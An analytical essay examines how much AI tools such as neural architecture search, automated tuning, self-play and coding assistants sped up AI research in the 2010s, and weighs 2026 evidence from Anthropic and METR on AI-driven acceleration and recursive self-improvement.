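AI labs could measure how much staff and compute contribute to better algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests giving teams randomly chosen amounts of each or, more cheaply, asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice as much of either. But the results would apply to research today, when ideas may be harder to find than they were in 2012.

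### What counts as research effort

Counts of authors leave out many engineers, as well as ideas from other fields. The transformer, for example, uses the shortcuts between layers that had made ResNet successful at recognising images. A count of language researchers alone would leave out the work that went into those shortcuts.

Bloom and colleagues faced the same difficulty with artificial light. Its price has fallen enormously, but the research behind that fall includes work on electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs. They could not measure all of this research, so they left lighting out of their study.

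Correcting these omissions would move r in different directions. Counting researchers in neighbouring fields would usually raise it, because established fields grow more slowly than new ones. Allowing for the inexperience of the many newcomers would also raise it. But shared software and extra chips let each person do more, so effort may have grown faster than headcount, which would lower r. These errors make any precise value of r unreliable, but they are no reason to think that effort had no effect.

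### Chance and older ideas

Some of the progress of the 2010s may have come from much earlier research. By 1989, researchers had trained convolutional networks, the type that AlexNet used, to read handwriting, and the LSTM dates from 1997. Both became far more useful once faster chips and more data arrived. If old ideas explain the gains, dividing the gains by the number of researchers in the 2010s credits those researchers with earlier work.

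This objection applies better to AlexNet than to the 44-fold gain in efficiency that followed. Batch normalisation and many of the other improvements after 2012 were new, though they built on older work.

Luck is harder to rule out as an explanation. Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020 when its developers added a small neural network to judge positions, and nobody could have predicted the date from a smooth equation. Algorithms also improve much faster for some problems than for others. Forethought cites a study of algorithms in general, which found that for very large problems, nearly half of the algorithm types examined had barely improved in decades, while about a quarter had doubled in efficiency in less than a year on average.

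Individual researchers may have been replaceable, though. In December 2013, two researchers in Amsterdam published the variational autoencoder. A group at DeepMind independently published nearly the same method a month later. When two groups reach an idea at almost the same time, the state of the field probably matters more than either group's brilliance. Even chance discoveries can come sooner in a larger field, because more people might stumble on a given idea.

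Luck matters most when a few ideas produce most of the gains. According to Gundlach and colleagues, this happened in language models, where the transformer was responsible for much of the measured progress. If its inventors had found it two years later, the efficiency record up to 2020 would look quite different, even with the same number of researchers and the same compute. In image recognition, the gains after AlexNet came from many separate improvements by different groups, so one or two lucky discoveries could not explain them.

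## Did AI tools help to develop AI before 2020?

Automated tools contributed a little to the better algorithms of the 2010s. EfficientNet, which matched AlexNet with 44 times less compute, got its basic design partly from an automated architecture search. Other programs tuned settings, labelled images and played millions of games to produce training data. These are the best counterexamples to the claim that AI systems did no material part of the work of developing AI, but most of them replaced something other than a researcher. Architecture search came closest to doing a researcher's job, and it probably saved a few months at most.

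### Searching for network designs

Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, used one neural network to design others. Their "controller" network wrote out each design as a list of choices. For every layer, it chose the number of filters (small windows that slide across an image looking for a pattern) and their height and width. The search then repeated four steps:

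1. The controller proposes a design.
2. A program builds that network and trains it for 50 passes through 45,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection with ten categories.
3. The program tests the network on 5,000 other photographs.
4. If the network scores better than earlier designs did on average, training makes the controller more likely to repeat its choices. If it scores worse, training makes them less likely.

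The search trained 12,800 networks in all, 800 at a time, each on its own graphics chip. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimates that it used 22 to 31 petaflop/s-days of compute. That is roughly 250 to 350 times the compute of the experiment that introduced the transformer. The higher estimate assumes that the search ran for 28 days. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of the field, gives two weeks, which would halve that estimate.

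The best network the search produced mislabelled 4.47 percent of the test images. Zoph and Le then added 40 filters to each layer themselves, which reduced the error to 3.65 percent. Two versions of DenseNet, which people had designed, scored 3.74 and 3.46 percent. With some human help, the search had produced a network about as accurate as those designed by people. People had also written the list of options the search chose from, including shortcuts between layers, which they already knew to be useful. Removing the shortcuts from one of the search's designs raised its error from 5.50 to 7.97 percent.

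Zoph and Le also searched for a replacement for the LSTM, the standard unit in language networks at the time. The unit they found raised the BLEU score of Google's translation system by 0.5 points on an English-to-German test. BLEU measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. Seven months later, the transformer, which people had designed, beat Google's system by almost four points on the same test.

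Later searches used less computing power and produced better networks. In *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017), Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues searched only for a small building block, using 500 chips for four days. They themselves chose the 13 operations the search could use, all common in published networks, and decided how to stack copies of the block into a full network. The largest network produced this way, NASNet, labelled 82.7 percent of ImageNet photographs correctly with one guess. SENet, the hand-designed winner of the 2017 ImageNet contest, did equally well but needed 78 percent more operations per image. A version of NASNet small enough for phones scored 74.0 percent, compared with 70.9 percent for ShuffleNet, a hand-designed rival.

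For EfficientNet, Tan and Le (2019), in *EfficientNet*, rewarded the search for saving operations as well as for accuracy:

reward = accuracy × (operations ÷ target)^−0.07

Doubling the operations multiplies the reward by 2^−0.07, or about 0.95, so a design that doubles them must raise accuracy by about 5 percent, say from 70% to 73.5%, to keep the reward the same. The search built its network mainly from a block that people had designed for an earlier phone network.

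Automated architecture search produced only the smallest EfficientNet. Tan and Le made the larger ones by scaling it up with their own rule. Each time the compute roughly doubled, they made the network 1.2 times as deep and 1.1 times as wide, and the images 1.15 times as large in each direction. The same rule improved hand-designed networks, so EfficientNet's results were only partly due to the search.

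### Random search and human designers as rivals

A search can find good designs just by trying many, so to learn how much the controller adds, researchers compare it with a program that picks designs at random from the same options. Zoph and colleagues found that their controller's best design was over one percentage point more accurate on CIFAR-10 than the best random one. But random search did better than it had in the 2016 study, which they took as a sign that they had chosen a good set of options.

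Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, tested random search more fairly by stopping the training of poor candidates early. On CIFAR-10, it reached an error of 2.85 percent, compared with a published 2.89 percent for ENAS, a leading search method. On a language test where lower is better, it scored 56.4 and ENAS scored 56.3. A newer method, DARTS, beat this version of random search, but by less than earlier comparisons had suggested. Li and Talwalkar also checked 12 recent conference papers on architecture search and found that none supplied everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

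The two tests in that study were small. *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?* (Bender, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared the methods on larger image tasks and found that a learned search did substantially better on some of them. The controller therefore helped, but how much depended on the task and the options people gave it.

Human designers also caught up with the searches quickly. Ten months after EfficientNet, Radosavovic, Kosaraju and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Network Design Spaces*, started with about 10^18 possible networks and trained random samples of 500. They looked for what the good ones had in common, narrowed the options and sampled again. This led to a simple formula for the width of each part of a network. With comparable training, their networks were more accurate than EfficientNets that used the same number of operations, and ran up to five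 times as fast on graphics chips.

Their comparison used short, simple training. In *Revisiting ResNets*, Bello, Fedus and colleagues (2021) question whether the advantage would hold with the best training methods. Bello's team, which included Zoph, returned to ResNet, the hand-designed network from 2015. Better training alone raised the accuracy of a large ResNet from 79.0 to 82.2 percent, and two small design changes, both in common use since 2018, raised it to 83.4. The resulting networks were about as accurate as EfficientNet and ran 1.7 to 2.7 times as fast on Google's TPUs. This work came after the decade ended, but it suggests that researchers could have reached EfficientNet's accuracy without architecture search.

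### Tuning settings and altering training images

Before training a network, researchers choose settings called hyperparameters, such as how far each round of training adjusts the parameters. Programs that choose these settings date back to the 1990s, before the deep learning boom (Feurer and Hutter, 2019). One common method, Bayesian optimisation, uses the results so far to estimate how well untested settings would work and how uncertain each estimate is. It then tests the most promising setting and updates its estimates.

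DeepMind used this method on AlphaGo. Its researchers had first varied one setting at a time and played 1,000 games for each value, but this took too much computation. According to *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo* (2018), automated tuning before the match against Lee Sedol raised the program's win rate in self-play games from 50 to 66.5 percent. *Learning to Play* (2026) adds that DeepMind tuned AlphaGo Zero the same way and then reused those settings for AlphaZero.

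Automated tuning did part of researchers' job, since they would otherwise do this tedious work by hand. But in a survey of authors at two leading conferences, most respondents still tuned by hand or with very basic algorithms, according to Mila's *Improved Deep Learning Workflows Through Hyperparameter Optimization with Oríon*. Varoquaux describes the questionnaire in *Survey of machine learning experimental methods at NeurIPS 2019 and ICLR 2020*.

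Google researchers also automated data augmentation, the practice of rotating, shifting or recolouring training images to give a network more varied examples. In 2018 they introduced AutoAugment, which learns the most helpful alterations. RandAugment, introduced a year later, picks alterations at random. Bello and colleagues report that AutoAugment does slightly worse than RandAugment, so learning which alterations to use seems to have been unnecessary.

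### Models that make or choose training data

Some models did work that translators or paid labellers would otherwise have done. In 2015, Rico Sennrich, Barry Haddow and Alexandra Birch of the University of Edinburgh introduced one such method, back-translation, to neural networks. Training an English-to-German model requires matching sentences in both languages, but most German text has no English translation. A German-to-English model can produce one. Its English may be clumsy, but the German was written by a person, so the English-to-German model still learns to produce natural German. The method improved scores by about three BLEU points.

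In Google's Noisy Student, a network trained on ImageNet labelled 130 million more images, and a new network then learned from both sets. The new network reached 88.4 percent accuracy on ImageNet. Within a year, the Vision Transformer reached 88.6 percent without this method, although it learned from a Google dataset of 300 million images. Distillation, the method behind DistilBERT, also trains one model on another's outputs.

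GPT-3 also depended on a model to filter its training data. Brown and colleagues started with 45 terabytes of compressed web text, far too much for people to sort. They trained a simple classifier to recognise pages similar to those Reddit users had linked to, then cut the collection to 570 gigabytes by filtering it with the classifier and removing duplicates.

Self-play went furthest, because it needed no human examples at all. AlphaGo Zero improved by repeating this cycle, with the settings that *Learning to Play* lists:

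1. The best network so far plays 25,000 games against itself, searching through possible continuations before each move.
2. Training adjusts a copy of the network to predict the moves the search preferred and the winner of each game.
3. After every 1,000 adjustments, the copy plays 400 games against the best network and replaces it if it wins more than 55 percent.

The cycle works because looking ahead finds better moves than the network's first guess. *Warm-Start AlphaZero Self-Play Search Enhancements* (2020) describes the search as turning the network's move probabilities into improved ones, which then become the training examples. Training on these examples improves the network's guesses, which helps the next search find even better moves. The original AlphaGo had learned from about 160,000 games between strong human players, while AlphaGo Zero played 30 times as many against itself in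 three days.

### Chip layout and code completion

In April 2020, Google researchers described a system that learned to arrange the components of a computer chip, a job that can take engineers weeks. They reported in *Nature* the following year that the system took under six hours to produce layouts at least as good as the engineers', and that Google had used it for its next TPU.

Other specialists disputed the results. In 2023 a group at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the system and found that commercial software and simulated annealing, an older method, generally did better. The Google researchers replied that the group had not first trained the system on earlier chips, as it requires, and had used far less compute. *Nature* kept the paper and published an addendum with more detail in 2024. Whoever is right, the system came too late to affect the 2010s, since even GPT-3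 was trained on chips that dated from 2017.

In 2018 Microsoft released IntelliCode, which helped programmers write code by listing the most likely suggestion first, based on patterns from about 2,000 open-source projects. In 2019 TabNine began using a model based on GPT-2 to suggest the rest of a line. Both tools saved typing and looking things up, but programmers still had to know what the code should do.

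OpenAI's tests show that the language models of 2020 could have added little to AI development. In 2021 its researchers gave GPT-3 a set of 164 short programming problems, and it solved none. Codex, a descendant of GPT-3 with further training on code, solved 28.8 percent on its first attempt. That June, GitHub released a preview of Copilot, which ran on Codex.

### What counts as AI assistance

A tool gives AI assistance only if it stands in for a researcher or engineer, so it helps to ask what people would have done without it:

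| Tool | Without it, people would have | AI assistance before 2020? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | used records of human games | no, it replaced data |
| Back-translation and automatic labelling | paid translators and labellers, or used less data | no, they replaced data |
| Automated tuning | tuned by hand | yes, on a small scale |
| Architecture search | tried designs by hand | partly |
| Chip layout | placed components by hand | no, it came too late |
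| Code completion | typed more | yes, but very little |

Self-play is a hard case because it resembles the feedback loop that forecasters worry about. A better player produces better games to train on, which produce a better player without human intervention. But AlphaGo Zero gained only skill at Go, which it could not use to design a better network or search. People made the changes that led to its more efficient successor, AlphaZero.

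Counting self-play as AI assistance would also leave forecasters without a baseline. In 1992, IBM's TD-Gammon learned backgammon by playing against itself and came close to the level of the best human players. If that was AI assistance, very little of AI's history would be free of it, and the term would no longer describe anything new.

Architecture search is a stronger example of AI helping to develop AI, because choosing a network's design was a researcher's job. But much of the process just used compute to try many designs. A program that draws designs at random, trains them overnight and keeps the best is ordinary software, even if it saves a researcher some thinking. The AI's own contribution is the improvement of learned search over random search, which ranged from almost nothing to substantial in the studies above.

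Architecture search was also a narrow part of the job. Researchers interviewed for Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* described planning as vital but fairly quick, and said coding and debugging took far more of their time. Architecture search didn't do the coding or debugging, and somebody had to write the code that trained 800 networks at once. The early searches also used enormous amounts of compute, which may be the resource that matters most. Five researchers from leading companies, interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), thought a shortage of compute for experiments would probably hold back progress even if AI did all the thinking.

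### How much slower the decade would have been

Image recognition is the best place to make an estimate, because architecture search had its greatest success there. From 2012 to 2019, effective compute on ImageNet doubled about 19.5 times, or once every 4.3 months, if training compute doubled every six months. The table credits architecture search with the whole 1.8-fold gain that Hernandez and Brown measured for EfficientNet over the best earlier network, and makes generous guesses about the other tools:

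| Tool | Assumption | Doublings lost without it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture search | it produced all of EfficientNet's 1.8-fold gain | 0.85 | 3.7 months |
| Automated tuning and augmentation | they made training 1.2 times as efficient | 0.26 | 1.1 months |
| Code completion | it made efficiency grow 5 percent faster for two years | 0.08 | 0.3 months |

Together, these come to about five months in seven years, or 6 percent. Nobody has measured the 1.2-fold gain or the 5 percent. For comparison, when Google tested a more advanced code completion tool on over 10,000 of its programmers in 2022, the time between one test of their code and the next fell by 6 percent. Few researchers had a tool that good in 2018 or 2019.

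The figure for architecture search is probably too high, because people designed EfficientNet's main block and found other efficient networks within a year. Hernandez and Brown also relied largely on what the inventors of each network credited for its success, and they note that inventors have a reason to stress what is new. But the search may have helped more at higher accuracy. EfficientNet needed a tenth of the compute to match ResNet-50, a stronger network from 2015. Crediting that entire saving to architecture search would raise the delay to 14 months, but would also imply that researchers found no other improvement in four years.

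For language, the delay would probably have been shorter. GPT-3 relied on the transformer and the Adam optimizer, both of which people designed. Some language models did use designs found by automated search. In 2019 Google researchers used such a search to improve the transformer, and in early 2020 Google built a chatbot called Meena on the improved version. But GPT-3, a much larger model that OpenAI trained that year, did not use this version.

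If self-play counts as AI assistance, then AI helped a great deal in games, even if it did little elsewhere. Without self-play, DeepMind would have had to rely on games played by humans, and there is no good way to estimate how many years it would have taken to reach AlphaGo Zero's strength.

A better estimate would need records of how researchers spent their time before and after they adopted these tools, and a fair comparison between two teams with the same compute, only one of which could use architecture search. No laboratory seems to have published either. The survey covers conference authors, but the heaviest users may have been engineers at companies such as Google, which began selling architecture search to its cloud customers in 2018. If those engineers routinely used it on the company's own speech or advertising systems, little of that work would appear in published research.

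## Did progress change once AI tools could help?

The estimate that AI tools saved researchers a few months in the 2010s depends on several guesses, but progress after 2020 offers a check. If AI assistance matters, then once good tools arrived, progress should have been faster than growth in compute, staff and money can explain. AI systems did start improving faster in about 2024, but that was before the tools were much use to AI developers. The better evidence of an effect starts in late 2025 and comes mostly from one company, Anthropic, which has withheld much of it from the public.

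### What theory predicts

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) combines an idea production function with a standard economic model of automation. In this model, research consists of many tasks, and AI gradually takes over more of them. If AI does half the tasks, people can spend all their time on the other half and get twice as much done on each. AI may also do far more work on its own tasks than people did. This speeds up research further, but only to a point, because the tasks people still do limit the overall pace.

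If AI does a share x of the tasks, the smallest and largest effects on the speed of research are:

smallest speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − x)

largest speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − x)^3

The exponent of 3 comes from Davidson's guess about how severe the bottleneck is.

| Share of research tasks AI does | Smallest speed-up | Largest speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01× | 1.03× |
| 5% | 1.05× | 1.17× |
| 20% | 1.25× | 1.95× |
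| 50% | 2× | 8× |
| 75% | 4× | 64× |

AI assistance therefore has little effect at first and a much larger one later. In a shorter summary, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson guesses that automating 20 percent of AI research tasks would make research about 1.3 times as fast, and automating 40 percent would make it about 1.8 times as fast. In the full model's best-guess scenario, it takes about 12 years of human effort alone to get from AI that could do a fifth of the economy's cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them, but five years with AI's help.

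Overall progress speeds up less than research does, because some progress comes from larger training runs. Suppose compute and better algorithms each supply half of the growth in effective compute. If AI doubles the speed of algorithmic progress while compute grows as before, overall progress is 1.5 times as fast. Doubling the overall pace would require algorithms to improve three times as fast. If AI did 5 percent of the research, overall progress would be 2.5 to 8 percent faster, which is too little to detect in the available data. Davidson adds that the boost shrinks over time, because faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner.

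### When the tools began to help

Copilot appeared in 2021, but AI coding tools seem to have had little effect on how much code developers produced until several years later. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* shows that the amount of code each of the company's engineers merged, or added to its shared code, stayed constant from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when the company's AI model, Claude, could run code itself instead of only suggesting code for an engineer to copy. It rose faster in 2026, when models could work on their own for longer.

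METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, ran a randomised trial between February and June 2025, just as the tools were improving. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent and afterwards thought it had cut it by 20 percent, but the tasks took them 19 percent longer with AI. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the abstract of METR's paper.

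The trial was small, it tested tools that soon became outdated, and developers working on familiar code may gain less from AI than other people do. METR tried to repeat it with newer tools, but by then some developers were unwilling to do certain tasks without AI. If they withheld the tasks where AI would have helped most, the later results understate its benefits. The 2025 trial still shows that developers can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down, which is a reason to distrust self-reported gains.

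Most of the 2026 figures are self-reported. These all come from Anthropic:

| Measure | Earlier | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Merged code that Claude wrote | low single digits before February 2025 | over 80% in May |
| Code merged per engineer | 2024 level | 8 times as much in the second quarter |
| Speed-up of training code in a recurring test | about 3× in May 2025 | about 52× in April |
| AI research that Claude "leads" | under 1% in February 2026 | 26% in August |

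Tom's Hardware points out that nobody had audited the coding figures, which appeared days after Anthropic filed to go public. Anthropic also used its own models to judge how much research Claude was leading. The company concedes that the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity rather than quality.

Even a true eightfold gain in coding would speed up research by much less. If a researcher spends 40 percent of the week coding and now codes eight times as fast, the same week's work takes 65 percent as long. That makes the researcher about 1.5 times as productive.

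Staff give much higher estimates. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using Anthropic's best internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice what they had reported a few months earlier. The numbers came partly from informal polls on Slack. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered them very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and a faster individual doesn't make the whole company equally fast. METR (2026) had also criticised an earlier staff survey for its sample size and the way Anthropic framed the questions.

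*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, examines an earlier claim of a fourfold gain. Taken literally, the claim would mean that AI was as useful to Anthropic as having every technical employee do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour. Redwood Research thought this very unlikely.

### How fast AI systems improved

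The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into a single score, so researchers can compare models evaluated on different tests. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 15 points per year after April 2024, roughly 90 percent faster than before.

AI assistance is unlikely to explain that change. In 2024 Anthropic's engineers were merging no more code than in 2021, and in METR's trial the following year, AI slowed experienced developers down. A more likely cause is reasoning training, in which a model practises on problems whose answers a computer can check and learns to work through many steps before it answers. OpenAI released the first prominent model of this kind, o1, in late 2024. People had found a new way to use compute, and test scores in mathematics and programming rose quickly.

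The index has risen at a similar rate since then. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, an increase of about 16 points a year. The scores of released models showed little sign of further acceleration in the year when AI came to write most of Anthropic's code.

METR's time horizon also began growing faster in about 2024. *METR Time Horizons* reports that METR originally found it doubled every seven months, or about 3.3-fold growth a year. For models released in 2024 and 2025, it doubled about every three and a half months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. METR's first evidence for the change came from only six models, though later models confirmed it. METR also considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models reached that level in 2026, when AI tools were probably starting to matter most.

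*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, halving about every nine months. That is close to the eight-month halving time that Ho and colleagues estimated for language models from 2012 to 2023. The seven-year average could hide faster progress at the end, and GPT-2 is an easy model to match. Still, this is some evidence that people and AI together have not improved algorithms dramatically faster than people did before.

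### Other inputs grew too

Compute and staff also grew in these years, so a faster pace alone doesn't show that AI helped. Estimates collected in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggest that staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, and that the total number of AI chips now grows about 3.3-fold a year. The number of machine learning researchers probably grew by only 10 to 30 percent a year in the 2010s, but that figure covers the whole field, so it is not directly comparable with growth at a few successful companies.

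A single impressive model is also poor evidence of a new trend. After Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (spring 2026) concluded that it was too early to tell whether progress had sped up. Mythos might have been better because of an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic could not repeat. AI revenue was also growing faster, but mainly because Anthropic was catching up with OpenAI.

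To separate these causes, researchers need to know how much compute each model used, how many people worked on it and how good the unreleased models are. Companies keep most of this secret, but later in 2026 Anthropic let METR see some of it.

### The dispute over Anthropic's pace

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The company had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests were too easy to measure further gains (Benzinga, 2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the private version of the report was less clear-cut. The central estimate in that version was just below a twofold speedup. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two.

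Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes him calling on the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models."

METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They examined test scores, compute and staff numbers, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on November 5. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimates varied widely, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports:

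| Method | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index | 1.9× (95% range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative ways of analysing the scores | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4× |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2×, but 1.3× or 3× would not surprise it |

METR gets a lower figure when it includes other developers, and it offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, making the later rise look steeper, or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to the tests than competitors' models.

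Much of the evidence of acceleration comes from unreleased models. Infobae reports that Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model gave a 1.7-fold acceleration, and that METR's figure was higher because it included newer internal models. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, acknowledges that the released models alone could support a different account, in which progress jumped with Mythos but otherwise continued at the same rate. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.)

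METR also looked for the cause of the acceleration and was confident that it was not faster growth in training compute. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR thought that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration in late 2025 but could not explain why it had lasted. METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026.

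The 80 percent is AI's share of the acceleration, not of all Anthropic's progress. If the pace was 1.9 times the old one, AI accounted for 80 percent of the extra 0.9, or 0.72. Without AI, the pace would have been about 1.18 times the old one, so AI made progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. If the acceleration was only 1.3-fold and AI accounted for half of it, AI made progress about 1.13 times as fast. If the acceleration was threefold and AI's share was 80 percent, AI made progress about 2.1 times as fast.

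The estimate could be too high or too low. According to Infobae, METR warns that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks with easily checked answers. METR also warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. A slow baseline would make the later pace look faster by comparison. But the baseline period runs to October 2025, when Anthropic's engineers were already using AI heavily, so the comparison may miss some of AI's effect.

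Outsiders also cannot check most of the reasoning. METR states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision, arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and would help other companies go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up research but found it "hard to say exactly how much," and promised a separate company report on the pace of progress.

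Anthropic's estimate of "not yet by a factor of 2" and METR's of "around twice" are close, and both are uncertain. Brinsa reports that METR used figures from Anthropic's private August report to calculate that one indicator implied a 1.97-fold acceleration. METR thought the public version of the report understated how fast research was accelerating. The difference between the two estimates matters mainly because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling as a threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the company has already crossed that threshold, according to a comment that Zvi quotes.

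Anthropic published its coding figures in June. In *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog*, Marcus objected that they showed only faster coding under human control, and that human-level AI would need new ideas. METR's findings partly support him, because staff told METR that most of the acceleration came from AI assisting people rather than doing research on its own. But a tool that does part of an engineer's job can speed up progress even if people come up with all the important ideas.

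A better public measure may be on the way. In late November, Zvi's *AI #196* reported that OpenAI had published figures showing how its language models' perplexity had improved over time, and had asked other laboratories to do the same. Perplexity is a model's loss expressed as a number of equally likely choices. It can still show progress when models already score nearly full marks on a test. But the figures cover only the first stage of training, so they would miss gains from later reasoning training.

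### Could AI keep speeding itself up?

AI can make research faster without starting a self-sustaining acceleration, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* defines as AI progress that keeps getting faster even if the number of people and the amount of compute stop growing. Better algorithms produce a more capable model, which does more research and finds further improvements. Progress accelerates on its own only if this extra research outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

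The paper estimates that for the feedback loop between AI progress and AI research to sustain itself, a one-point gain on the Epoch index would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Since coding agents appeared, the figure has been around 9 percent, so the loop would have to be about two-thirds stronger. The 9 percent comes from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, and METR's trial suggests such reports can be badly wrong. The paper also finds evidence that the figure has been rising. In a note for METR (2026), two of its authors call the calculation "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

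In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam estimates that the feedback loop of AI improving AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to cause an explosion. He agrees that AI already helps to improve AI and expects very rapid progress, but not an explosion. He also acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. These estimates differ widely because so little is known about the size of the effect. Neither contradicts METR's finding, because AI could double the pace of progress once and then not increase it further.

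*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes the speed of AI progress from the strength of the loop in which AI improvements lead to further improvements. It proposes measuring that strength with a number similar to the reproduction number epidemiologists use for infections. If each improvement leads to another half as large in the next generation of models, a gain of 10 is followed by gains of 5 and 2.5, and the effect dies out. If each leads to a larger one, the gains grow. Productive researchers can make progress fast even when the loop is weak, as they did in the 2010s, and a strong loop can exist for a while before progress visibly accelerates.

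### What this implies for the 2010s

If the effect of AI tools was hard to detect even when companies used them heavily, the much weaker tools of the 2010s are unlikely to have had a large effect. But a sizable effect can also be hard to detect when measurements are imprecise. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the compute needed for image recognition halved every 4 to 25 months, a range too wide to show whether a tool made algorithmic progress 30 percent faster.

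Davidson's formulas give a better reason to think the effect was small. They imply that AI tools would have had to do between 8 and 23 percent of the work to make research 1.3 times as fast. That is implausible for a decade in which most of the conference authors surveyed still tuned their networks by hand or with very basic programs, and architecture search needed more compute than most groups could afford. The earlier estimate of a 6 percent delay on ImageNet implies that tools did about 2 to 6 percent of the work, which is more plausible but still on the high side.

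Anthropic's coding record supports this conclusion. From 2021 to 2024 its engineers had language models far better than the code completion tools of 2019, yet they didn't merge more code per person. If those models made little difference at a company that builds them, tools that only finished a programmer's line are unlikely to have done much. This evidence comes from only one young company, and it concerns writing code rather than designing or tuning networks.

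A narrow tool might still have helped a lot with one part of the work. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists a 2016 project that used AI to find better ways of adjusting a network's parameters, which it calls a minor example of automating AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* explains why such tools usually cause only a temporary "growth spurt". If training requires two processes that each use half the compute, and AI nearly eliminates the compute needed for one, training becomes at most twice as efficient. After that, progress depends on the process AI can't improve. Architecture search may have been such a tool, since it could improve a network's layout but not collect images or invent a new kind of layer.

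The comparison is much less informative about self-play, which supplied training data instead of saving engineers' time. Even if coding assistants had been useless, self-play could still have been essential to progress in Go.
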